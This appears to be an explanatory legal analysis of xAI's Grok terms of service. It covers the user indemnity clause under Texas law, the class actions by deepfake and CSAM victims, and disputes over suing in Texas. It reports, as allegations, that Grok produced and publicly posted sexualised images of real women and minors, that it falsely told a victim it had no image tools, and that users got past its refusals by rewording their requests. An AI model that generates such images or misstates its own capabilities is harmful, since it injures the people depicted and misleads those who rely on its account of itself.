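xAI's terms can probably make a user pay only part of the cost of lawsuits against xAI. The indemnification clause that xAI invokes against Harwood is broad enough to cover nearly any lawsuit connected with a user's activity on Grok. But the terms specify Texas law, and Texas courts do not make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract says so explicitly. This clause does not mention xAI's negligence. xAI therefore has a weak claim to recover the cost of suits that accuse it of negligence, and victims who sue it have strong reason to make that accusation.

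### What the clause covers

Under the clause, which Techdirt reproduces from xAI's complaint against Harwood, the user agrees to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" xAI and its affiliates, officers, directors, employees and agents. X Corp. counts as an affiliate, so a user could also owe money for a suit against the social network.

The list of losses is just as wide. It includes claims, damages, liabilities, costs and expenses, with "reasonable attorneys' fees and court costs" among them. The user has to cover these losses if they relate to any of four things:

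- the user's access to or use of the services;
- the user's content or outputs;
- the user's violation of the terms or of any law;
- any third-party claim that results from these, such as a claim for invasion of privacy or for harm caused by content the user generated.

A loss has to fit just one of the four triggers, and only the violation trigger requires the user to have done anything wrong. The loss must be one "arising out of or in any way related to" the trigger. Texas courts usually take "arising out of" to require only some causal link, and "in any way related to" is looser still. If Harwood made the alleged images and someone in them sued xAI, that suit would fit all four triggers.

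### Which version each man accepted

A court would enforce the terms the user accepted, but it is unclear which terms Harwood accepted. The clause quoted in the complaint does not match the terms from before or after his alleged use of Grok. In xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), effective 9 June 2025, the indemnity is triggered by use of the service and its output, the user's input, or any violation of the terms. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 10 April 2026, contain the same sentence. Both also protect more people than the quoted clause does, including xAI's suppliers, licensors and contractors.

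Harwood's alleged uploads ran from December 2025 to February 2026, between the dates of those two versions. *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* (Zhu, 2025) reported that xAI replaced the June terms in early November. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* (Belanger, 22 January 2026) reported that the company changed them again a day after a woman gave notice that she would sue it. One of these versions may contain the four-trigger clause, or the complaint may quote a different xAI document.

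The quoted clause may come from a different document. It covers "User Content or Outputs", but the June 2025 and April 2026 terms define user content to include outputs, which would make "or Outputs" redundant. The evidence is weak because lawyers often write redundantly. If Harwood contests the case, he can make xAI prove which text he agreed to.

The version of the terms that applied to Bloodworth is easier to identify. The AI Incident Database dates his alleged misuse to 22 April 2026, twelve days after the April terms took effect, and ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification Obligation To xAI* records the three-trigger clause on xAI's site on 5 May. But the April terms do not cover Grok on X, which has its own terms. If he used Grok there, xAI would need to base any indemnity claim on X's terms.

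xAI may also have to show that each man accepted the update in force at the time. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called courts "inconsistent on this issue" in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

The June 2025 and April 2026 versions of the terms both specify Texas law, and the versions between them probably do too. The differences in the indemnity probably matter little, because neither wording mentions xAI's own negligence.

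### Defence costs, indemnity and damages

The clause requires users to defend and indemnify xAI. Even without it, xAI could claim ordinary damages for breach of contract.

xAI's request is based on the duty to defend, which begins when somebody sues the company. The user has to pay for xAI's defence whether or not the accusations are true, so courts generally decide whether the duty applies by comparing the accusations with the contract. Insurers routinely take on this duty and choose the lawyers themselves. xAI is very unlikely to let Harwood run its defence, so he would only have to pay for it.

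The duty to indemnify covers what xAI finally has to pay the victim, so it depends on the outcome of the victim's suit. In *Ingersoll-Rand v. Valero* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that a claim for this kind of indemnity does not mature until the indemnified party's liability to a third party is fixed and certain. A judgment usually fixes that liability.

Ordinary damages compensate xAI for its own losses from the user's broken promise. xAI might try to include its legal bills from victims' suits, but Texas courts have disagreed about whether damages can include the cost of litigation against someone else. That uncertainty is a good reason for xAI to rely on the clause. Its fees for suing Harwood are a separate matter, because Texas law lets a party that wins damages on a contract claim recover its fees for that case from an individual.

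### xAI's own negligence

The main obstacle for xAI is the express negligence rule, which the Texas Supreme Court adopted in *Ethyl v. Daniel Construction* (1987). Ethyl had hired Daniel for construction work, and an injured Daniel employee sued Ethyl for negligence. Ethyl wanted Daniel to pay under a clause that covered losses from the work. The court refused, complaining that drafters kept finding ways to write such clauses without openly stating what they meant. It held that a party that wants indemnity for its own negligence must say so in specific terms in the contract.

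The rule is easy to satisfy. Two years later, the same court enforced a clause in *Atlantic Richfield v. Petroleum Personnel* because it expressly included "any negligent act or omission" of the company seeking payment. xAI's clause has no such wording, and a broad phrase like "any and all claims" does not satisfy the rule.

xAI could reply that it wants Harwood to pay for his conduct, not for its own. If a jury later cleared xAI of any carelessness, the company would have spent a fortune on lawyers because of what he allegedly did. This is xAI's most sympathetic argument, and in Texas it runs into two precedents.

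In *Ethyl*, the company argued that Daniel should at least pay for the part that was Daniel's fault, but the court held that a contract must meet the same test even to require that. In *Fisk Electric v. Constructors & Associates* (1994), the court applied the rule to defence costs. It held that the rule's application depends on what the injured person claims, so a company cannot collect its legal fees by showing afterwards that it was not negligent. *Fisk* is especially damaging to xAI because xAI is reportedly asking for defence costs.

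The clause would not become enforceable if a lawsuit claimed that Grok's design was defective instead of claiming that xAI was negligent. In a 1994 case between a power company and a railway, the court extended the requirement to strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness.

xAI has more room with claims that rest on neither ground, such as a pure privacy claim. The express negligence rule would not block indemnity there, and xAI could try to recover the part of its legal bill that went into those claims. It would have to divide the bill, which is difficult when the same lawyers defend every claim with the same evidence.

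The indemnity in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) still does not mention negligence, although the company updated the terms on 27 October under its newest name. The next section does mention it, limiting the company's liability to users for "tort (including negligence)". Even if the update had added negligence to the indemnity, the change would probably have come too late for images that the two men allegedly made months before.

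The rule could help Harwood even if he never answers the lawsuit. The court in *Fisk* treated it as a rule for interpreting contracts, so Judge O'Connor could reject the indemnity based on xAI's own quotation.

### Whether a user would notice the clause

Under Texas law, a clause that shifts the cost of a company's own negligence must also be conspicuous. In *Dresser v. Page Petroleum* (1993), an oil company sued contractors over work on its well. The contractors relied on terms on the back of a form, printed without headings or contrasting type, that released them from liability. The Texas Supreme Court held that such terms bind a party only if a reasonable person ought to have noticed them. Capitals, larger type or a contrasting colour can make a clause conspicuous.

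In xAI's April 2026 terms, the disclaimer of warranties and the limit on the company's liability are in capitals. The indemnity clause between them is in ordinary type, so a reader skimming for important terms would see the capitalized sections first.

The complaint calls the clause "clear and conspicuous", which suggests that xAI's lawyers had *Dresser* in mind. They can point out that it has its own heading, "Indemnity". *Dresser* also makes an exception for a party who actually knew of the clause. xAI says Harwood opened more than one account, so he may have clicked past the terms more than once, but that would not prove he read them. xAI can at least argue that the clause is conspicuous, but its layout cannot make up for the missing reference to negligence.

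### Unfair terms and unlawful acts

A court can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning so one-sided that no fair contract would include it. Texas judges decide this by looking at the circumstances when the parties made the contract. They do not strike down a term merely because a large company wrote it and the customer could not negotiate it.

The indemnity clause is arguably one-sided. The April 2026 terms set no limit on what a user can owe xAI under it, but they cap what xAI can owe a user at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. They also exempt consumers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland from the indemnity, so xAI can evidently offer Grok without it.

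xAI can answer that such clauses are normal. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms with automated tools, counts this type on 225 of 343 platforms. xAI can also say that anyone can avoid this particular bill by not making sexual images of real people. That is a strong reply in a case with allegations like Harwood's, and a judge is unlikely to find the clause unconscionable for his benefit. The judge could also avoid the issue by applying the express negligence rule.

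Courts are also reluctant, on public policy grounds, to let people pass on the cost of harm they caused deliberately, because that would give them less reason to avoid causing it. In *Zachry Construction v. Port of Houston Authority* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to let a contract shield a party from the consequences of its deliberate wrongful conduct. This principle matters if a victim proves that xAI acted deliberately or recklessly, for example by keeping a feature available when it knew what people were doing with it. It does not protect Harwood from paying for his own alleged acts.

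xAI would say that no court has found it did anything of the kind, that Grok refused many requests and that the company reports CSAM to the authorities. As long as the accusations are unproven, that is a fair answer. But it does leave xAI with an awkward gap between the two rules. If a victim proves negligence, the clause fails for lack of express wording, and if a victim proves intent, public policy stands in the way. The clause works best when xAI is sued without any fault of its own, and few victims will sue on that basis.

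### Asking for payment before a victim sues

A federal court can decide only real disputes, not hypothetical ones, so a claim must be ripe, meaning that the events it depends on have happened or are close enough to happening. There was no known suit by a victim in Harwood's case, and Masnick wrote in Techdirt that it was unclear what xAI hoped to get from the indemnity.

In *Maryland Casualty v. Pacific Coal & Oil* (1941), the US Supreme Court let an insurer seek a ruling on whether its policy covered an accident, even though the injured man had not yet won his case. That helps xAI because it shows that a court need not wait for a final judgment. But the injured man had already sued. If no victim has sued, a judge would have to guess who might sue, what they might allege and whether the allegations would involve xAI's negligence, which could decide the request under *Fisk*.

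xAI's best response is that the risk is concrete, since it says real people appear in the alleged images, and that a ruling now would save everyone a second lawsuit. It could also ask the judge to declare only what the clause means and leave the amount for later. The judge might agree, but could just as well rule on the alleged breach and dismiss the request for future costs without preventing xAI from making it again. If a victim did sue over Harwood's alleged images, much of this objection would disappear.

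Bloodworth's case is riper because a judge can already rule on the duty to defend by comparing the first Arkansas family's allegations with the clause. A ruling on the duty to indemnify normally has to wait until the family wins or settles.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out legal fees for now. Suppose a victim sues xAI and a user and wins $1 million. The jury puts 60% of the fault on xAI and 40% on the user, who has $150,000 in assets that creditors can reach.

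Suppose also that Texas rules on shared fault apply, under which a defendant with more than half of the fault may have to pay the whole judgment. The victim collects the full million from xAI, which has the money, and xAI then seeks reimbursement from the user.

Under full indemnity, the user owes xAI the entire $1 million. Under contribution, which is a right to recover the other wrongdoer's share, the user owes $400,000. The right to contribution comes from Texas statute, not the terms of service, so xAI would keep it if the indemnity clause failed. Without either right, xAI would bear the whole cost.

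| Invented example, in dollars | Full indemnity | Contribution by share of fault | Clause fails, no contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Victim receives | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| User owes xAI | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| User can pay xAI | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 |
| xAI bears | 850,000 | 850,000 | 1,000,000 |

Full indemnity and contribution cost xAI the same amount here, because the user runs out of money long before paying 40% of the judgment. The indemnity clause would only leave this user with a larger unpaid debt. It would matter more against a rich user. Someone with $2 million would pay the whole judgment under full indemnity, while under contribution xAI would have to pay $600,000 of it.

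Legal fees make little difference to this result. Contribution does not normally cover a defendant's own legal fees, but an enforceable clause would. If xAI spent another 300,000 dollars on its defence, the clause would raise the user's debt to 1.3 million dollars, but xAI would still collect only 150,000.

The no-contribution column shows a realistic scenario if xAI settles. In *Beech Aircraft v. Jinkins* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that a defendant who settles a plaintiff's whole claim cannot demand contribution from another wrongdoer. Most civil suits settle, and after a settlement the clause may be xAI's only way to recover money from the user. The express negligence rule would still apply to the clause.

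The victim does worse in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, which is the general rule in Arkansas. xAI would pay 600,000 dollars, and the victim would have to collect the other 400,000 from the user, who has only 150,000, so the victim would end up with 750,000. If the clause were enforceable, xAI could also demand its 600,000 back from the user. If xAI and the victim divided the user's money in proportion to their claims, xAI would get 90,000 dollars that would otherwise have gone to the victim, who would end up with 660,000.

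### Users who break no law

Masnick objects in Techdirt that xAI's reasoning would also apply to users who break its terms but not the law. This objection is even stronger for the indemnity, because three of its four triggers do not require the user to violate anything.

Suppose a user asks Grok about a neighbour, the answer includes a made-up criminal record, and the neighbour sues xAI for defamation. The user asked an innocent question, but the suit relates to the use of the service and to its output, so the clause literally covers it. The clause also covers a suit against xAI by a politician over a lawful cartoon that a user made with Grok. If the politician lost, the user would still owe xAI its legal fees under the clause as worded, even though nobody did anything unlawful.

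Children can use Grok from the age of 13 with a parent's permission. SpaceXSI's October 2026 terms make the parent "responsible for all use of the Service". Texas law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, but a parent who has accepted these terms would not have that right.

The clause could seem to apply to victims who sue xAI, but Texas courts usually prevent this by reading indemnity clauses to cover claims by outsiders, not disputes between the parties to the contract. In a New York case, xAI has argued that a woman accepted its terms when she asked Grok to remove images of herself, according to Belanger. If that were right, her lawsuit would arguably relate to her use of Grok, and xAI could try to make her pay its costs.

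Masnick is right about the wording, though the practical danger is smaller. The express negligence rule would protect the innocent user whenever the outsider accused xAI of negligence, and a judge would be much more willing to find the clause unconscionable in such a case than in Harwood's. xAI can also point out that the two users it is known to have sued over alleged CSAM both face criminal charges, but that was its choice, and the clause doesn't limit xAI to pursuing such users. xAI could have limited the indemnity to users who break the law or knowingly violate the rules, which would still cover everything it alleges against Harwood and Bloodworth.

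## What do the victims suing xAI say the company did wrong?

The victims say that xAI built Grok to make sexual images, charged for it and left out safeguards that its competitors use, although it could foresee that people would use the tool on photographs of real women and children. They are suing in two proposed class actions in federal court in San José, California. A woman whose photograph Grok had altered on X filed the first in January 2026, and three Tennessee girls filed the second in March. In July, the girls' lawyers added two plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both suits accuse xAI of negligence, the claim whose costs xAI is least able to pass on to users through its indemnification clause. Press reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling in either case on whether xAI is liable.

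### The January suit

The first plaintiff posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X on 2 January. The next morning she found that the Grok account had publicly posted a revealing version of it, according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that her law firm, Berger Montague, filed on 23 January. X at first refused to take the picture down, then removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. Nothing on the picture showed that AI had made it. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it had no image tools. She says she lost about five hours' pay dealing with the incident.

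These are allegations, but X should be able to check most of them, since the picture and her reports passed through its systems. xAI does not appear to have publicly disputed her account of the picture.

By the summer the case had four plaintiffs, KQED reported. A second woman says the Grok account posted at least six altered images of her over two days, and a man says he found two altered images the day after he posted a photograph. The fourth plaintiff's images did not appear on X. MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reported on 1 May that the plaintiffs' lawyers had also widened the accusations to cover sexual images of children.

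The original complaint made eleven legal claims, and the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the court to decide nearly all of them under California law. The central claim, design defect, is that xAI's design made Grok unreasonably dangerous, whether or not the company was careless. As a fallback, the plaintiffs claim a manufacturing defect, meaning that Grok departed from its own design. That claim is an odd fit for software, but it addresses Musk's earlier statement that an illegal image would be a bug. Other claims include invasion of privacy, public nuisance, commercial use of a person's likeness, and defamation, on the ground that viewers could mistake the fake pictures for real ones.

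The proposed class is everyone in the United States shown in a sexualised or revealing deepfake that Grok made and spread without their consent. Berger Montague cautiously estimates that this includes hundreds of people. The complaint also cites a New York Times estimate that at least 1.8 million of the images Grok posted in nine days probably sexualised women. Many of those images may show people abroad, or the same people repeatedly. If the judge finds that California law does not protect people in other states, the lawyers want a smaller class for South Carolina.

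The plaintiffs want damages, including punitive damages, and the revenue xAI made from the images. They also want an injunction and a court-supervised search for other victims, whom xAI would have to pay.

### The March suit

The second case began after an anonymous Instagram user told a Tennessee girl in December 2025 that someone she knew had put sexual images of her on Discord, a chat platform. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed with a smaller firm on 16 March, gives her account. On Discord she found images of at least 18 other girls, many from her school, apparently made from ordinary photographs on social media. Police arrested the suspect in late December and searched his phone, and in February they told two more girls that he had images of them. Both were still minors when they sued.

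According to the lawyers, police also told the families that the suspect had traded such files online and that the images are now in a national database of known CSAM. NCMEC will notify the plaintiffs whenever the files appear in a criminal case, possibly for the rest of their lives.

All of this comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, who do not name the suspect. But an arrest and a database entry leave official records, so getting either wrong would be a foolish risk for the lawyers.

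On 7 July, a week before xAI sued Harwood, the lawyers amended the complaint. A Wyoming woman in her twenties now alleges that a relative used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of her as a child, and that he traded them online. She also accuses xAI of failing to give investigators information they asked for. The relative died two days after police searched his devices and charged him, so no criminal trial will test her account. NCMEC declined to comment on her allegations, and neither the Wyoming investigators nor xAI replied to reporters, according to *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

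The Wisconsin plaintiff alleges that a classmate's adult relative used Grok on a photograph taken when she was 14. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reported that police had arrested and charged him.

The March complaint contains thirteen claims. The three that could cost xAI the most are under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain CSAM crimes sue for $150,000 each without proving how much they lost. That is 200 times the $750 minimum under the California likeness law that both suits also rely on. Even a class of 1,000 members would bring the claims to $150 million. The lawyers write "per victim" in one place and "per violation" in another, and the second could mean far more money for a victim with thousands of images.

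Masha's Law covers altered photographs as well as real ones. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), which the lawyers cite, a federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 award to two children after a lawyer turned stock photographs of them into sexual images for courtroom exhibits. But that lawyer made the images himself and knew what he was making. The plaintiffs here have to show that xAI knowingly produced, distributed or possessed CSAM, and xAI can argue that knowing a tool is open to abuse is different from knowing about a particular image.

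The lawyers also accuse xAI of profiting from sex trafficking. This is probably the hardest claim to win, because the statute concerns commercial sex acts and the people shown in generated images did not perform them. Four more claims are for different forms of negligence, including xAI's alleged failure to report CSAM as federal law requires. The remaining claims, which include design defect and public nuisance, largely match those in the January suit.

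The plaintiffs want damages and a court order requiring the companies to install better safeguards. They proposed a class of everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs Grok altered into recognisable sexual images, and they estimate that it includes at least thousands of people. Since July they have proposed two nationwide classes, one against each company, with separate groups for Tennessee, according to Lieff Cabraser.

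A judge still has to approve the classes in both suits. xAI can argue that the members have too little in common, since different users made the images at different times and through different parts of Grok. The January plaintiffs have the easier task because the Grok account posted images like theirs publicly, so X should have records of what the account made and when. Images from private accounts and other companies' apps are harder to trace.

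### The safeguards that xAI allegedly left out

Both law firms argue that the AI industry already had standard methods to prevent such images. Berger Montague says Google and OpenAI use them, and describes what xAI allegedly did with each method.

| Safeguard | How it works | What the January plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The developer removes sexual and abusive pictures before training, so that the model is less able to make them | xAI did not use standard methods |
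| Red teaming | Outside experts try to defeat the protections before release | xAI did not do this adequately |
| Prompt filter | Software rejects a risky request before the model makes an image | xAI did not set it up properly on X |
| System prompt | The model receives standing instructions with every request | xAI's instructions allowed adult sexual content and did not forbid deepfakes of women |
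| Image classifier | Software checks the finished image before the user sees it | xAI had none, or it did not work well |

The hedges in the last column are sensible because nobody outside xAI can see most of its protections. Lieff Cabraser went further in March and wrote that xAI had used none of the industry's standard methods. That claim is hard to defend, because the firm acknowledges in the same complaint that a system prompt told Grok not to create CSAM, and xAI says Grok refused many of Harwood's requests. The January claim that the safeguards were poor should be much easier to prove.

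Lieff Cabraser makes a more ambitious argument that a company cannot reliably stop CSAM if its image generator makes sexual images of adults. The model has also learned from ordinary pictures of children, and it can combine the two. On this view, a safe image generator must refuse all sexual images, and the lawyers say every other major AI company chose that design. "Spicy" mode would then be a defect in itself, no matter how good its filters were.

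This is partly right, since no filter catches everything. But an image generator that forbids all sexual content also relies on filters that can fail, so the two approaches differ only in degree. Other companies have also had more problems than the lawyers suggest. Michigan Public noted that 2025 updates to Google's and OpenAI's image tools also let users make images of real people in bikinis. That is probably xAI's best answer to the claim that everyone else had solved the problem. But when NPR tested the three companies' chatbots in July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's refused such a request, while the free version of Grok returned an error.

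The plaintiffs also point to signs that xAI knew its protections were weak. In July 2025, less than two weeks before Grok Imagine came out, a senior employee wrote that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team. When an X user was surprised that xAI did any safety work, the employee answered, "working on it." In November, xAI published instructions telling Grok to assume good intent and stating that "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage". The instructions look bad for xAI, but the lawyers do not show that they also applied to the image generator.

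After the scandal broke, a researcher reviewed 800 archived links to Imagine's output and found that just under a tenth of the images appeared to include CSAM. Archived links are not a random sample, so a court could not use the figure to determine how common such images were. But it suggests that Grok's own app and website had a problem that the public counts did not capture.

The dates matter because xAI could only act on what it knew at the time. By 1 January, the day before the first plaintiff posted her photograph, an xAI employee had replied to a user who pointed out that Grok was altering photographs of children. But the Tennessee suspect was under arrest by then, so the January scandal is of little use to the lawyers for the three girls in that case, who need evidence from 2025.

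The plaintiff in another proposed class action alleges that xAI trained Grok further on abusive images Grok had made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

### Did xAI sell the ability to make such images?

Both suits allege that xAI's motive was money. In January 2026 xAI charged $30 a month for SuperGrok, a subscription it had advertised as including "Spicy" mode. Musk had defended the mode in August 2025 by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax, two rival video formats. The victims' lawyers interpret this as a reference to the wider choice of pornography on VHS.

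The victims object most strongly to what xAI did on 8 January, when it limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. People who asked for such edits then got a reply with a link to buy a subscription. Berger Montague's complaint describes the previous two weeks, when any X user could make a limited number of images without paying, as a free trial.

*Tennessee Minors Sue Musk's xAI, Alleging Grok Generated Sexually Explicit Images* (Hayek, 2026) reported that X's safety account also said the limit would help hold abusers accountable. This is plausible, because a payment card can usually be traced to a name. xAI may have wanted both accountability and subscriptions. The limit did not end the practice. Researchers estimated that Grok's account was still making 1,500 such deepfakes an hour on 9 January. That was far fewer than Genevieve Oh had counted a few days earlier, though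 the two counts may have used different methods.

Neither law firm says how many people subscribed in order to make undressed images of someone, which weakens the claims over commercial use of a likeness. The California law applies only if xAI used the plaintiffs' likenesses to advertise or sell something, and making a picture of a woman at a stranger's request is not obviously advertising. The firms try to meet this requirement with the free-trial argument, which fits the public images on X much better than private ones that nobody else was supposed to see.

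### Which model made the Tennessee images?

The Tennessee suspect used a phone app other than Grok's own, and police told a plaintiff's mother that it ran on xAI's technology, according to the March complaint. The lawyers allege "on information and belief" that the app's maker had bought access from xAI. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

If the victims are right, xAI could not easily avoid blame by pointing to another company's app. Grok's image model runs on xAI's own servers, so a request typed into that app would still go to xAI, which would generate the image and send it back. On that basis, the victims say xAI itself produced, possessed and distributed the files.

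xAI certainly sells such access. On 28 January 2026 it announced a service that lets other companies build Grok Imagine into their products, and it named customers such as HeyGen and Invideo. The lawyers do not say that any of them made the app in question. The suspect could not have used that service anyway, because police had arrested him a month before it launched. xAI may have sold access in some other way earlier, but the announcement does not prove it.

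In July the lawyers added that the app relied on Stability AI's tools. One app can offer several models, so this does not necessarily contradict what police reportedly said about Grok. But it weakens the three girls' case against xAI, which is not to blame for a picture that Stable Diffusion made. Records from the phone or the app's maker should show which model produced which file. The Wyoming and Wisconsin plaintiffs say the men used Grok, so they do not have this problem and are important to the case against xAI.

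The plaintiffs have to argue differently against Stability AI. Its models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them on a private computer and remove the protections. The company generally cannot see what people ask for, and the images did not come from its servers. The plaintiffs therefore challenge how it trained and released the models.

The victims allege that Stability AI trained early versions of its model on data it knew contained CSAM. CyberScoop reported that a Stanford study found such material in the training data. The study supports the allegation about the data, but it was published in 2023, after the first version was released, so it doesn't show what the company knew at that time.

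The plaintiffs also say that Stability AI put stronger limits into version 2, lost users because of them, and then loosened the limits. Independent research offers some support for this. According to Michigan Public, researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a later model produced a higher share of sexual content. The pattern fits a commercial motive, though other changes between versions could also explain it. Stability AI told NPR that it has "robust safeguards" and that it is "categorically wrong" to suggest safety is not a top priority for the company. It could also blame whoever built the app, especially if that person removed its protections.

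### xAI's defence so far

In the January case, xAI has mostly fought over procedure. The judge refused its request to have the plaintiffs' real names disclosed. On 28 September he also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. These rulings did not decide whether Grok was defective.

Press coverage does not appear to report a detailed answer from xAI to the accusations in either suit. The company sent its usual automatic reply when Bloomberg Government asked about the first suit for *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Its defence has to be inferred from Musk's posts and from what the company wrote about Harwood. Musk said on 14 January that Grok makes images "only according to user requests". xAI argues, in effect, that users made the images, not the company.

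### Two pictures of the user

The victims' lawyers say xAI should have expected customers like the man it describes in its suits against users. xAI alleges that he lied about who he was and kept trying until he got past Grok's repeated refusals. When Musk warned in January that users would face consequences, he was replying to someone who had compared criticism of Grok to "blaming a pen", according to Gizmodo.

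Berger Montague wrote that X users had used Grok "as intended or in reasonably foreseeable ways". Foreseeable use is the more important part of that claim, because a manufacturer can be liable for a misuse that it could have foreseen. Lieff Cabraser also relies on foreseeable use, but it adds that the users who made CSAM used Grok "as intended". xAI can attack the claim of intended use more easily by pointing to its own rules.

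The victims' lawyers also blame the users. Lieff Cabraser calls them predators, and police have arrested or charged the men in all three states. The two sides disagree about whether xAI shares the blame.

xAI's picture fits some cases better than others. It fits Harwood well, if the allegations against him are true. It fits the January wave badly, since people made their requests in public and the Grok account often just complied.

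The plaintiff in the Wyoming case alleges that her relative chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models. If that is true, he used Grok because its safeguards were weak, and xAI can hardly call them irrelevant to what he did with it. But the claim is third-hand, since police told the plaintiff and her lawyers passed it on, and the relative is dead. xAI's logs would be better evidence. Thousands of images with few refusals would support her, while a long record of refused and reworded requests would look much more like xAI's account of Harwood.

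## Can xAI force people who sue it to do so in Texas?

xAI can sometimes force them to, if they accepted its terms of service or those of X. It has a much weaker case against people who never did. Both contracts contain a forum-selection clause, a term that fixes which courts will hear disputes. In June 2026 a federal court in New York enforced such a clause against Ashley St. Clair, who had sued xAI under her own name over sexual images that Grok allegedly made of her. California judges refused to send two other suits to Texas, one in August and the women's class action in September.

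### How the clause works

A plaintiff can normally choose among several courts, often including one near home. But if the plaintiff agreed to a forum-selection clause, the company can ask the judge to transfer the case. Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *Atlantic Marine* (2013), courts generally enforce such clauses except in unusual cases, according to Midpage's *Coast Runner Inc. v. Kickstarter*. Ordinary inconvenience is not enough to avoid enforcement. A California judge sent a suit by the software company Eliza Labs to Texas because Eliza Labs had not shown "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025).

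Transferring a case to Texas can also change which law applies. When a defendant has a case transferred for convenience, the new court still uses the original state's rules for choosing the governing law. Under *Atlantic Marine*, those rules don't carry over if the plaintiff sued elsewhere despite a valid forum-selection clause.

The clause generally binds only plaintiffs who agreed to it. A victim who never used Grok or X has not agreed to it, even if someone else uploaded her photograph. Courts do sometimes hold outsiders to such a clause. Courthouse News' *Media Matters v. X* (2025) reports that a California federal court found that X's clause could bind X's own foreign affiliates, because they had plausibly claimed benefits under the contract. But a victim who sues for negligence or invasion of privacy claims no benefit under xAI's terms, so that exception should not apply to her.

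It is less clear whether xAI can force someone to sue in Texas if they had an X account but never asked Grok for the images. St. Clair said this was her situation.

### St. Clair and xAI sue each other

St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. Later that day xAI moved her case to federal court in Manhattan and sued her in Texas, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. xAI alleges that she broke her user agreement by suing outside Texas, and is seeking money from her. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said she had never seen a defendant do this.

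xAI's suit is a separate case (7:26-cv-00005) before Judge O'Connor, although the press called it a countersuit. An ordinary counterclaim would have stayed with the New York judge.

St. Clair argued that the terms did not apply because she was suing over images made without her consent, not over her own use of the platform (Nolan, 2026, *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*). The strength of that argument depends on how the terms are worded. One version of X's clause covers disputes over "your or others' use of the Services", as recorded on a site that reviews terms of service (Dr_Jeff, *The court of law governing the terms is in a jurisdiction*). Read literally, that includes a stranger's request to Grok. Reports differ on whether xAI relied on X's terms or its own.

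The two cases then ran side by side:

- **January:** The New York judge asked why her case should not go to Texas and refused to order immediate restrictions on xAI, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026).
- **April:** St. Clair asked O'Connor to throw out xAI's suit, calling it "jurisdictional bullying" meant to pre-empt her own case, Law360 reported.
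- **23 June:** The New York court enforced the clause. She had conceded that she had seen the terms, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing.
- **July:** She asked a federal appeals court to step in. The New York judge refused to delay the transfer in the meantime, finding that she had not shown she was likely to succeed, as Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reported.
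- **August:** xAI asked O'Connor to keep its suit alive, arguing that she had broken the terms and that the dispute belonged in Texas, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

Press coverage up to early December does not appear to report O'Connor's decision or the result of her petition to the appeals court.

The June ruling weakens St. Clair's charge of bullying, since a court outside Texas agreed that the clause bound her. But it also makes xAI's separate suit look unnecessary. In the Media Matters case, the court explained that the organisation had to sue for breach because foreign courts could not transfer X's cases to the agreed forum. The New York court could transfer St. Clair's case, and xAI sued her before that court could decide. xAI now stands to win mostly money, presumably for what it spent fighting over location. Such a claim could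 frighten other victims away from suing near home, even those the clause does not bind.

### Did Grok's users see the terms?

xAI lost its argument for Texas in a privacy suit by Austin Skaggs, a Californian who had opened a Grok account in September 2025. On 13 August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman held that he had not received clear enough notice of the clause to agree to it.

According to PPC Land, the sign-up page had a black background and four sign-up buttons, followed by a line for people who already had an account. At the very bottom, below an empty space, a notice in small gray text with a white link stated that users agreed to the terms by continuing. xAI called this notice a "prominent banner". Freeman replied that "calling something 'a prominent banner' does not make it so".

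The chat page had a similar notice far below the box where users type, and its links were not underlined. Freeman accepted that someone who opens an account and uses it repeatedly should expect some terms to apply, but this did not excuse xAI from showing them properly. Rob Freund, a lawyer who analysed the ruling, pointed out that a compulsory checkbox would have avoided the problem.

On 22 October another California judge, Noël Wise, reached a similar conclusion about a Grok account opened in March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026). That dispute was about whether a subscriber had to use private arbitration instead of a court, but it depended on the same sign-up notice.

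| Case | Date of ruling | What the plaintiff saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliza Labs v. X | October 2025 | Conceded seeing the terms | Texas |
| Doe v. X | November 2025 | A banner shown for a month | Texas |
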